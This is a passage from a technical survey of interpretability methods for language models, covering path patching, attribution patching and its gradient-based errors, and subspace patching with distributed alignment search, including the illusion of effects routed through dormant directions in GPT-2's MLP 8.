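Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and receiver to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path. Giving each appearance its own variable makes it possible to corrupt some paths and keep the others clean:

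$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Corrupting only $x_3$, for example, tests the path that goes through both blocks.

Each additional sublayer doubles the number of paths, so GPT-2 small, with 24 sublayers, has about 17 million. If we count its heads separately, there are 13 ways through each attention sublayer (12 heads or none) and two through each MLP, which gives $26^{12} \approx 10^{17}$ paths, even before we distinguish positions or the three inputs of a head. That is too many to test. Wang and colleagues kept the search small by working backwards from one group of receivers at a time, but a search like this follows only the branches that looked important at the previous step. The next section covers gradient estimates, which make each measurement take much less computation.

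Researchers can also write down the paths they think matter, corrupt all the others at once and see how much of the behaviour survives. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads in a small two-layer model. In the usual explanation, an induction head looks for a position marked as coming right after an earlier copy of the current token, and copies the token at that position. The paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding paths that let the heads, for example, match longer sequences or favour tokens that tend to recur raised the figure to 73.5%.

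The score is strict, because errors on different tokens can't cancel out. But it tests only whether the chosen paths are sufficient. If the answer is the majority output of several components and they all agree, any majority of them gets a perfect score, and the test won't show that the others also contribute. An explanation that includes every path scores 100% by definition, so a high score means little unless the set of paths is small.

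### What to freeze, and states that no input produces

Whether a path counts as "direct" depends on what the experimenter freezes. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" path from a head to the logits can pass through any number of MLPs. They did this partly because removing any single MLP after the first did little harm. But removing all the MLPs after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the MLPs do something essential that a circuit of only attention heads leaves out.

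*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that a circuit's score also depends strongly on how researchers test it. It notes that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. In another example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is corrupted.

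Freezing also creates combinations of activations that no prompt would produce. If the sender is a Duplicate Token head, for example, the S-Inhibition heads receive a state in which the Induction heads have marked "John" as a repeat but the Duplicate Token head has not. Rushing and Nanda warn that models never learned to handle such states and may respond erratically. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend using the same corrupted prompt for every path in a test, so that at least the corrupted parts are consistent. If the model averages three copies of the same quantity, corrupting all three from one prompt gives a normal value, while using three prompts gives a blend that may never occur.

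### Whether a head's effect carries over

A circuit diagram combines effects that researchers mostly measured one patch at a time. Suppose patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5. Using that number elsewhere in the circuit assumes B would have the same effect if an earlier head A had also changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out when patching one component at a time can test this assumption.

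They first consider an idealised case in which one number describes each head's output, $a$ for A and $b$ for B, and B responds to A along a straight line, $b = ma + c$. Patching A moves the pair along this line. Patching B changes $b$ while $a$ stays at its clean value $a_0$. The experiment therefore visits only two lines in the plane, and the interaction

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero on both. We could add any multiple of it to a theory of how the two heads combine, and the theory would fit the data equally well.

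The same reasoning shows how much the experiment misses. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. Along one line it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which four numbers determine. The two lines share the clean point, so the experiment determines 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the 10 dimensions and misses the other 30%. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and the experiment determines 16 of the 56 dimensions, so it misses 71.4%.

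These percentages apply only to straight-line connections. If a normalisation step links the two components, single patches miss only terms of degree five or higher. If a softmax links them, single patches miss no polynomial term. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always had some sensitivity to every cubic interaction, but the evidence they gave was often weak. In 171 of the runs, patching both components together made the interaction that the connection predicts more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

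Kadu and colleagues then tested the assumption directly on the IOI circuit, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. They set both heads' outputs by hand and measured B's effect with A clean and with A changed. The difference between the two measurements is the interaction between the two heads, like the one in the AND and OR table. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. This figure is a root mean square over the states tested, and some states changed more, with the largest change in each run having a median of 17.4%.

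The paper describes this test as exploratory. The analysis was chosen after the data had been seen, and the data came from only three prompts. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small effect. The replication was also meant to compare these pairs with control pairs, in which heads with no known role in the task replaced the S-Inhibition heads, but most of the control effects were too close to numerical noise for a comparison.

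The small figure doesn't conflict with the circuit. S-Inhibition heads change what the Name Movers write by acting on their queries, but Kadu and colleagues held the Name Movers' outputs fixed. Their test shows that the two heads' outputs add almost independently once written. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads respond and found a much larger interaction, though it was with the Negative Name Movers. Corrupting S-Inhibition head 8.6 halved the effect of noising Negative Name Mover head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62.

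## Attribution patching: estimating the patch from a gradient

Testing every path or small component in a model takes too many runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, processes a 1,024-token prompt. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates the separate effects of patching each activation, all at once, from a gradient, which describes how the output would respond to very small changes in each activation.

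### One gradient for every patch

Let $M$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let $a$ be an activation in the corrupted run. A denoising patch moves $a$ from $a_{\text{corr}}$ to $a_{\text{clean}}$. If $M$ changed along a straight line, the effect would be the distance moved times the slope at the start:

$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

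The activation is usually a vector, so the dot product multiplies the change in each component by the corresponding gradient and adds up the results. Dividing this sum by the total effect gives an estimated recovery.

The calculation needs a forward pass on each prompt to get the two values of $a$, and a backward pass on the corrupted prompt to get the gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all activations together, so these three passes are enough for every patch. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. The saving is modest for the layer sweep in the IOI notebook, which took 180 patched runs, but much larger for finer patches. *Attribution Patching*, the 2023 post by Neel Nanda that introduced the method, gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each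 position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching.

A head's estimate over all positions is the sum of its estimates at each position, and an attention sublayer's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates. The effects of real patches don't add up this way when components interact. For example, if $M = xy$ and both inputs are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, patching both changes $M$ by 1, but the gradient in the corrupted run is zero, so every estimate is zero.

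### When the slope misleads

Suppose the metric is $\tanh(h)$, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, and the patch moves $h$ from −3 to 3. The slope is $1 - \tanh^2(h)$, which is 0.0099 at −3, so the estimate is 6 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.06. The real patch moves the metric from −0.995 to 0.995, an effect of 1.99, so the estimate is about 3% of the true effect. Taking the gradient in the clean run wouldn't help, because the curve is just as flat at 3.

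The true effect equals the distance times the *average* slope along the way:

$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}}) = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a M\big(a_{\text{corr}} + \alpha\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\big)\, d\alpha$$

A method called integrated gradients approximates the integral by measuring the slope at a few evenly spaced points. Five points are enough here:

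| $h$ | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.104 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.104 | 0.010 |

The average slope is 0.328, which gives an estimate of 6 × 0.328 = 1.97, close to the true 1.99. However, each activation has its own path, so one set of passes is no longer enough for all of them.

A gradient can also overestimate the effect of a patch. If $h$ moves from 0 to 3, the slope at the start is 1, so the estimate is 3, about three times the true effect of 0.995. For the opposite patch, from 3 to 0, the estimate is −0.03 and the true effect is −0.995. So the estimate can depend heavily on the direction of the patch even when the true effects are equal and opposite.

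### The first comparison with real patching

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They matched well for the outputs of attention heads, and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They also matched for the outputs of whole attention layers and MLPs, except the first MLP. The estimates were poor for the residual stream, although the heat map still roughly showed where the information was.

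Nanda's explanation rests partly on the size of the patch. One head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so a linear approximation is reasonable. Patching the residual stream is a larger change because it replaces everything at that position. The first MLP's output is also large compared with the stream at that point, and it acts as an extension of the embedding, where a point halfway between two words may not be meaningful.

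Layer norm explains the rest. Stretching the state doesn't change the rescaled result, so the gradient is zero along the state's own direction. This hardly matters for small patches, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions most small changes are nearly perpendicular to the state, but it matters more for large ones. Layer norm made the estimates poor even near the last layer, where Nanda had expected them to be almost perfect because little more than a linear readout remains.

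A simplified case gives the size of the error. Suppose only the final rescaling and a linear readout remain, the clean and corrupted states have equal lengths and an angle $\theta$ between them, and the logit differences are +3 and −3. The true effect is 6. The gradient leaves out the part of the change that lies along the corrupted state, and the estimate comes to $3 + 3\cos\theta$. The estimated recovery is therefore

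$$\frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}$$

where the true recovery is 1. At 60 degrees the estimate is 0.75, and at 90 degrees it is 0.5.

Nanda suggested treating the rescaling factor as a constant when computing the gradient, which makes the estimate exact in this example. Kramár and colleagues worked out the geometry for states of unequal length and found that freezing the factor nearly always helps when the two states are more than 60 degrees apart, but often makes the estimate worse when they are close together. Freezing the factor therefore suits patches of the residual stream better than patches of single heads.

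### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect, then run real patches from the top of the list. An overestimate wastes a run or two, but an underestimate can put an important component so far down the list that they miss it. They identified two common causes of underestimates in the Pythia models. Their experiments use noising, so they take the gradient in the clean run.

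The first cause is saturated attention. When only one key changes, a head's attention to that key's position follows a shifted and rescaled tanh curve. Our example from −3 to 3 corresponds to attention rising from 0.25% to 99.75%, and the gradient captures only 3% of that change.

The fix is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only to estimate their downstream effect. For a patched query, the method combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, runs the softmax, and multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, this fix accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components.

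The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. GradDrop corrects for this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, blocking the layer with the indirect effect gives 1, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The total is 1.1, which is divided by 11 instead of 12 to make up for the component's own layer, giving 0.1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but GradDrop only has to rank the component high enough for someone to patch it.

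GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, but it greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons in Pythia-12B. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of these neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which fits cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The benefit shrank when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. For sets of prompts, they recommend the attention fix alone for attention components and the plain estimate for neurons.

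On the IOI prompts, the corrected estimates did notably worse for denoising than for noising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. They also advise ordinary patching for whole layers, where they are less sure that the gradient is a good approximation. So attribution patching is least reliable for the large patches that make up a layer sweep, and it also saves the least compute there.

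### From components to connections

The same idea can estimate the effect of a connection, or edge, between two components, as path patching measures it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, call this edge attribution patching. For an edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$, the score is

$$(z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{v} M$$

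where $z_u$ is the sender's output and the gradient is with respect to the receiver's input in the clean run. The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver, so three passes supply everything needed to score all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Syed and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges as the circuit and compared it with circuits that people had found by hand for three tasks. On two of the three, the scores recovered these circuits better than ACDC, an automated method that removes edges one by one using real patches. But the scores matched real patching poorly. On a Python documentation completion task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. For the outliers that Syed and colleagues examined, the metric levelled off as the activation moved from clean to corrupted, as tanh does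 from 0 to 3.

These two findings are compatible, because finding a circuit requires only that roughly the right edges rank near the top. The hand-found circuits are also imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy test.

Edge attribution patching fails completely with one popular metric, the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs. This is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched run sits at the bottom of a valley where every gradient is zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solved this by averaging gradients along a path. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, from corrupted to clean, and average the gradient at each receiver:

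$$(z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_{v} M\!\left(e^{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{5}(e^{\text{clean}} - e^{\text{corr}})\right)$$

Here $e$ stands for the embeddings of the whole prompt. The method uses the same five passes for every edge, which avoids computing a separate path for each activation. Unlike in the tanh example, more steps don't guarantee that the average approaches the effect of patching one edge, because blending the embeddings changes all the activations together, generally not along straight lines. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes the method as the remedy for flat gradients, which can make an important edge look unimportant.

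Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits by corrupting every edge outside them and measuring how much of the behaviour remained. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, averaged gradients gave circuits at least as good as those from plain gradients, and often better. Circuits from real patches were sometimes better still. The researchers also found that a circuit can overlap heavily with the reference circuit and still fail this test.

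### How the methods compare

The most systematic comparison of circuits comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering several models and tasks. It builds circuits of different sizes with each method and measures how far each circuit's behaviour is from the full model's. The table shows the average distance, where 0 is best.

| Method for scoring edges | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
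|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Too slow |
| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gradients averaged over blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gradients averaged over blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that blending embeddings works best on average, but the advantage is small. Across all 11 combinations of model and task, the mean distance is 0.070 for blended embeddings, 0.082 for the plain gradient and 0.089 for blended activations.

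On Qwen, real patching did much worse than the methods that try to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They used fewer examples for real patching because it was so slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Either way, a good score on this benchmark is not evidence that a method accurately estimates the effects of patching.

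Other studies measure that accuracy directly. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the layer-norm factors, the attention weights and part of each activation function. They compared estimated effects with real ones on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with the ordinary gradient and 0.956 with relevance patching. Across eight models, the improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda's layer-norm problem is worst.

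An estimate that holds attention weights constant leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-Inhibition heads work. A high correlation across many components can hide this kind of error in a few of them.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network rather than in the patched component. Its correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Computing this term takes one more backward pass per component. In the tanh example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.06 to 0.41, which is still far too low. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives 1.98.

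They tested the correction on the five components with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Plain gradient | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Averaged along the patch, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
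| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |

In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked 7th by its real effect, but the plain gradient ranked it 27th and the correction moved it up to 12th. (This is one of the circuit's Previous Token heads, though Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head.) In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

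The results for facts are harder to explain. With enough steps, the two methods in the last columns should both approach the real effect. In Gemma-2-2B they agree almost exactly, yet both are off by about 41%. Perhaps the metric changes too abruptly along the path for either method to capture, or perhaps the gradient and the real patch didn't measure quite the same intervention. Curvature alone seems unlikely to explain such close agreement.

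Real patches of a few components can also correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that, within one prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for the unpatched components. They used their remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using every patch on the components with the largest estimates.

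Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error on some factual prompts and used it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new ones, which reduced the error by 75–79%. Reusing the effects measured on the first prompts as the averages for the new ones was 6 to 15 times worse, so the errors carry over better than the effects do.

### Checking the gradient against the total effect

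The flat line from patching every position provides a check on these estimates that needs no patched runs. At layer $\ell$, add up the estimates for all positions:

$$\hat{T}_\ell = \sum_i \left(h_{i,\text{clean}}^{\ell} - h_{i,\text{corr}}^{\ell}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\bigg|_{\text{corr}}$$

Because the estimates add up, $\hat{T}_\ell$ is the gradient estimate for patching the whole layer. At every layer that is a complete cut, the true effect of that patch is the total effect $T$, which the two forward passes already give. So $\hat{T}_\ell / T$ should be 1, and any difference is error in the gradient estimate. The ratio is 0.03 in the tanh example and $(1+\cos\theta)/2$ in the simplified layer-norm example.

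Plotting this ratio against depth also shows which layers cause the error. Write $\Delta h^{\ell}$ for the difference between the clean and corrupted states of the whole layer, $g^{\ell}$ for the gradient there, and $J$ for the matrix of slopes of layer $\ell+1$ in the corrupted run. Backpropagation computes $g^{\ell} = J^\top g^{\ell+1}$, so

$$\hat{T}_{\ell+1} - \hat{T}_\ell = g^{\ell+1} \cdot \left(\Delta h^{\ell+1} - J\,\Delta h^{\ell}\right)$$

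The bracket is the difference between the actual change in layer $\ell+1$ and the change predicted by a linear approximation. Each step in the curve therefore measures the error from treating one layer as linear. The remaining gap between the last layer's value and $T$ comes from the final layer norm, and also from the metric if it isn't linear in the logits. If most of the error is in this gap, freezing the layer-norm factor is a sensible fix. A jump at one middle layer is a reason to look for saturated attention or MLP neurons in that layer.

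The same check can help choose the number of steps for averaged gradients. When the path interpolates between embeddings, the sum at the embedding layer must approach $T$ as the number of steps grows. At later layers the sum may not approach $T$, because the states there don't move in straight lines. A gap that remains at those layers after adding more steps is error from using a path through the embeddings.

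The estimates at individual positions can be wrong even when the ratio is 1. Suppose $M = x^2 + 2y - y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ belong to different positions and both go from 0 to 1. Each has a true effect of 1. The gradient at the starting point gives estimates of 0 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, which add up to the correct total of 2. Errors can also cancel between prompts, so it is better to compute the ratio for each prompt before averaging. Estimates for single heads can be good even when the ratio is bad, because replacing a whole layer is a much larger change than replacing one head's output. To test those estimates, researchers still need to run some real patches, including on a random sample of the components that the gradient ranks low.

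## A subspace patch that works through a dormant pathway

A single component often carries several signals. The S-Inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, for example, carry both a name signal and a position signal, and patching a whole head replaces both. Subspace patching can separate them because it replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the model's answer exactly as expected even in a layer that plays almost no part in passing on the signal.

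### Replacing one direction

Let $h$ be an activation in the run that receives the patch, $h'$ the same activation in the other run, and $v$ a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. The patch replaces this value with the one from the other run and leaves the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. For several perpendicular directions, the patch makes the same replacement along each one. Patching a single neuron is subspace patching with $v$ along that neuron's axis. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that many familiar patches are special cases of subspace patching in this way.

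A layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to search for the right one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this. Earlier methods tried candidate locations by brute force and assumed that each variable has its own set of neurons. DAS works as follows:

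1. Choose a variable, such as which of two names comes first, and a place in the network to look for it.
2. Rotate the activations from two prompts with the same matrix. Replace the first few coordinates of one with those of the other, rotate back, and let the model finish its run.
3. Compare the output with the answer that would be right if only the chosen variable had changed.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the two agree more often. The model's own weights stay fixed.

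The researcher decides in advance how many coordinates to replace, although a later version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

The training signal in step 4 comes entirely from the output. DAS therefore returns whichever direction moves the output best, by whatever route.

### A network with three hidden units

A patch along $v$ can work only if the two runs differ along $v$ and the rest of the network responds to changes along $v$. A direction that carries the signal has both properties, but Makelov and colleagues noticed that a mixture of two unrelated directions can have both too. One is a disconnected direction, along which the runs differ but which has no effect downstream. The other is a dormant direction, along which the runs match but a change could affect the output.

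Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output through three hidden units, with input weights (1, 0, 1) and output weights (0, 2, 1).

| Unit | Value for input $x$ | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $x$ | 0 | Disconnected |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 2 | Dormant |
| $h_3$ | $x$ | 1 | Carries the signal |

Run the network on 1, which gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and patch from a run on 3, where the state is (3, 0, 3). Take $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant units. The two states extend $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $3/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so

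$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1,0,1) + \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2,1,1)$$

and the output is $0 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$. This is the same output as for an input of 3, although $h_3$ still holds the old value of 1. The table compares this patch with others.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
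| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, each with its own value | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The whole state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

The patch works because it adds part of the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs to $h_2$, which the output does read. Replacing both units with their own values from the other run is a larger patch that includes the direction $v$, but it does nothing because $h_2$ is 0 in that run.

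An equal mixture is the most effective, but unequal mixtures also work. If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the disconnected direction, the patch shifts the dormant direction by $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$ times the difference between the runs. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the difference. A search for directions with large effects will therefore tend towards equal mixtures.

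### The position signal in GPT-2 small

To test whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The layer 8 MLP (MLP 8) sits between the S-Inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the Name Movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues had found, however, that MLP 8 contributes little to the task.

The first prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the second is identical except that its first clause has "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary". In the second prompt the repeated name, "John", comes first, so the position signal steers the Name Movers away from the first name. A patch that moves this signal into the first prompt steers them away from "Mary", so the model should answer "John".

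Both prompts have the same answer, so the total effect is about zero and the usual recovery formula doesn't apply. Makelov and colleagues instead report the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and at 200% the wrong name leads by as much as the right one did before the patch. They also report how often the patch flipped the answer. They trained DAS on a few hundred pairs of prompts and tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

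| What the patch replaces, at the final token | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

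Replacing all of MLP 8 slightly increases the model's confidence in the right answer, while replacing one direction within it removes almost half the logit difference. The whole-stream result fits earlier work on the circuit, where reversing the position signal in the S-Inhibition heads removed 128% of the logit difference.

The rows without the disconnected part come from what the later debate treats as a nullspace test. MLP 8 has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix $W$ turns their activations into an output of only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space therefore have no effect on the output. They make up the nullspace of $W$, and every direction in it is disconnected. Any $v$ splits into a part $n$ in the nullspace and a perpendicular part $r$ that $W$ does read. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two runs' activations, the patch changes the MLP's output by

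$$(\delta \cdot n + \delta \cdot r)\,W r$$

The model normally ignores the difference in the bracket's first term, but here that difference helps set how much of $Wr$ the patch adds to the residual stream. The test removes this term by patching along $r$ alone, rescaled to length 1. A large drop in the effect means that it came mainly from $n$.

In MLP 8, $n$ and $r$ have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture expected from the toy example. If the effect is proportional to the patch's size, the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% implies that about 84% of the original patch came from the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also found that the MLP's output hardly affects how the Name Movers choose between the names until the patch is applied, when it pushes them strongly towards one name, depending on the order of the names.

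MLP 8 might represent name order in many dimensions, in which case a single direction would miss most of it. To test this, they also trained 100-dimensional subspaces. The one in MLP 8 removed 62% of the logit difference. When they split each of its directions into its two parts and replaced both parts separately, as in the toy patch that replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$, the effect fell to 17%. The same change barely affected the residual stream result, at 200% compared with 190%.

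### Why the residual stream direction looks sound

Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so there is no exact nullspace to test against. Makelov and colleagues approximated the connected part with the 192 dimensions that the three Name Movers' queries read. A random direction would have about half its length in those dimensions, and the learned direction has 91%.

Other evidence supports this direction too. They computed, without DAS, the direction that most changes how the Name Movers divide their attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction is 0.78, where random directions would score about 0.03, and patching along it removes 111.5% of the logit difference. The S-Inhibition heads are also the only heads whose output along the learned direction depends on the order of the names. So the heads that should write to it do, and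 the heads that should read it do. (It still has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it, which the next section takes up.)

Makelov et al. recommend running searches like DAS on the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. It contains everything earlier layers have written at that position, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. This advice is sensible, but the toy network shows that a bottleneck isn't enough. Its three hidden units are the only route from input to output, and the patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ still works through the dormant unit. The residual stream may be protected mainly by the number of later components that read it, which leaves few directions unused. Even so, some directions that later components do read might have little effect on a particular task.

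### The same result with random weights

Makelov and colleagues argue that almost any MLP between two communicating components will contain a direction like the one in MLP 8. Suppose an earlier component writes a signal along some direction of the residual stream and a later one reads it there. The MLP in between needs two things:

- **A dormant direction.** There are four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream, and $W$ can produce any vector in the stream. Some pattern of neuron activations would therefore write the signal, even if the MLP never produces that pattern on the task.
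- **A disconnected direction.** The MLP takes in the residual stream, signal included. Its nonlinearity distorts the geometry of the activations only moderately, so their projection onto the nullspace should still show which value the signal has. On ordinary text, the geometry before the nonlinearity explained about 80% or more of the variance in the geometry of that projection, in every layer except the first.

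Neither depends on anything the MLP has learned about the task. To test this, they drew random weights for an MLP, scaled so that its outputs were as large as those of MLP 8, and trained DAS on its neurons. They left the real MLP 8 in place and added to its output only the change that the patch made in the random MLP's output. Patching along the direction found in the random MLP removed more of the logit difference than patching along the one found in the real MLP 8.

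This control is stronger evidence than the nullspace test. Random weights give the same result, as they do for the flat line from patching every position, so success with DAS in MLP 8 can't show that MLP 8 learned to represent name order. It shows only that information about name order reaches the layer, which is true of any layer that reads the residual stream at that point.

### Factual recall and rank-one edits

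Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL. They took 40 pairs of facts that the model answers correctly, such as which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in. For each pair, they trained one direction in the space of MLP neuron activations at the last token of the subject. Patching along these directions very often made the model give the other fact's answer. Patching all of the layer's neurons had a negligible effect, as did patching along only the connected part of the direction. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and about 0.4 with the connected part.

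These patches are closely related to ROME edits, which add a rank-one matrix $ab^\top$ to $W$. For neuron activations $x$, with $x'$ from the other run, the edit and the patch change the MLP's output by

$$\text{edit: } (b \cdot x)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{patch: } (v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,W v$$

Either way, the layer's output changes by a fixed vector, scaled by a number that depends on $x$ along one direction. For any patch at one token, Makelov and colleagues construct a rank-one edit that gives exactly the same output at that token, with $a = (v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,Wv$ and $b$ chosen so that $b \cdot x = 1$. The edit is permanent and also acts on every other token, but in their tests this made almost no difference to the answers.

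Going from an edit to a patch is harder because $v$ must have length 1, which limits the size of the change. They therefore used a related intervention, $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$, in which $v$ can have any length. They required $Wv$ to point along $a$, which fixes the part of $v$ orthogonal to $W$'s nullspace up to a scale factor. They then chose the nullspace part to make the intervention match the edit as closely as possible. The match was good in layers 20 to 35 of the model's 48. But for every fact, when they removed the nullspace part, the rise in the new answer's probability fell below a thousandth of the largest possible rise.

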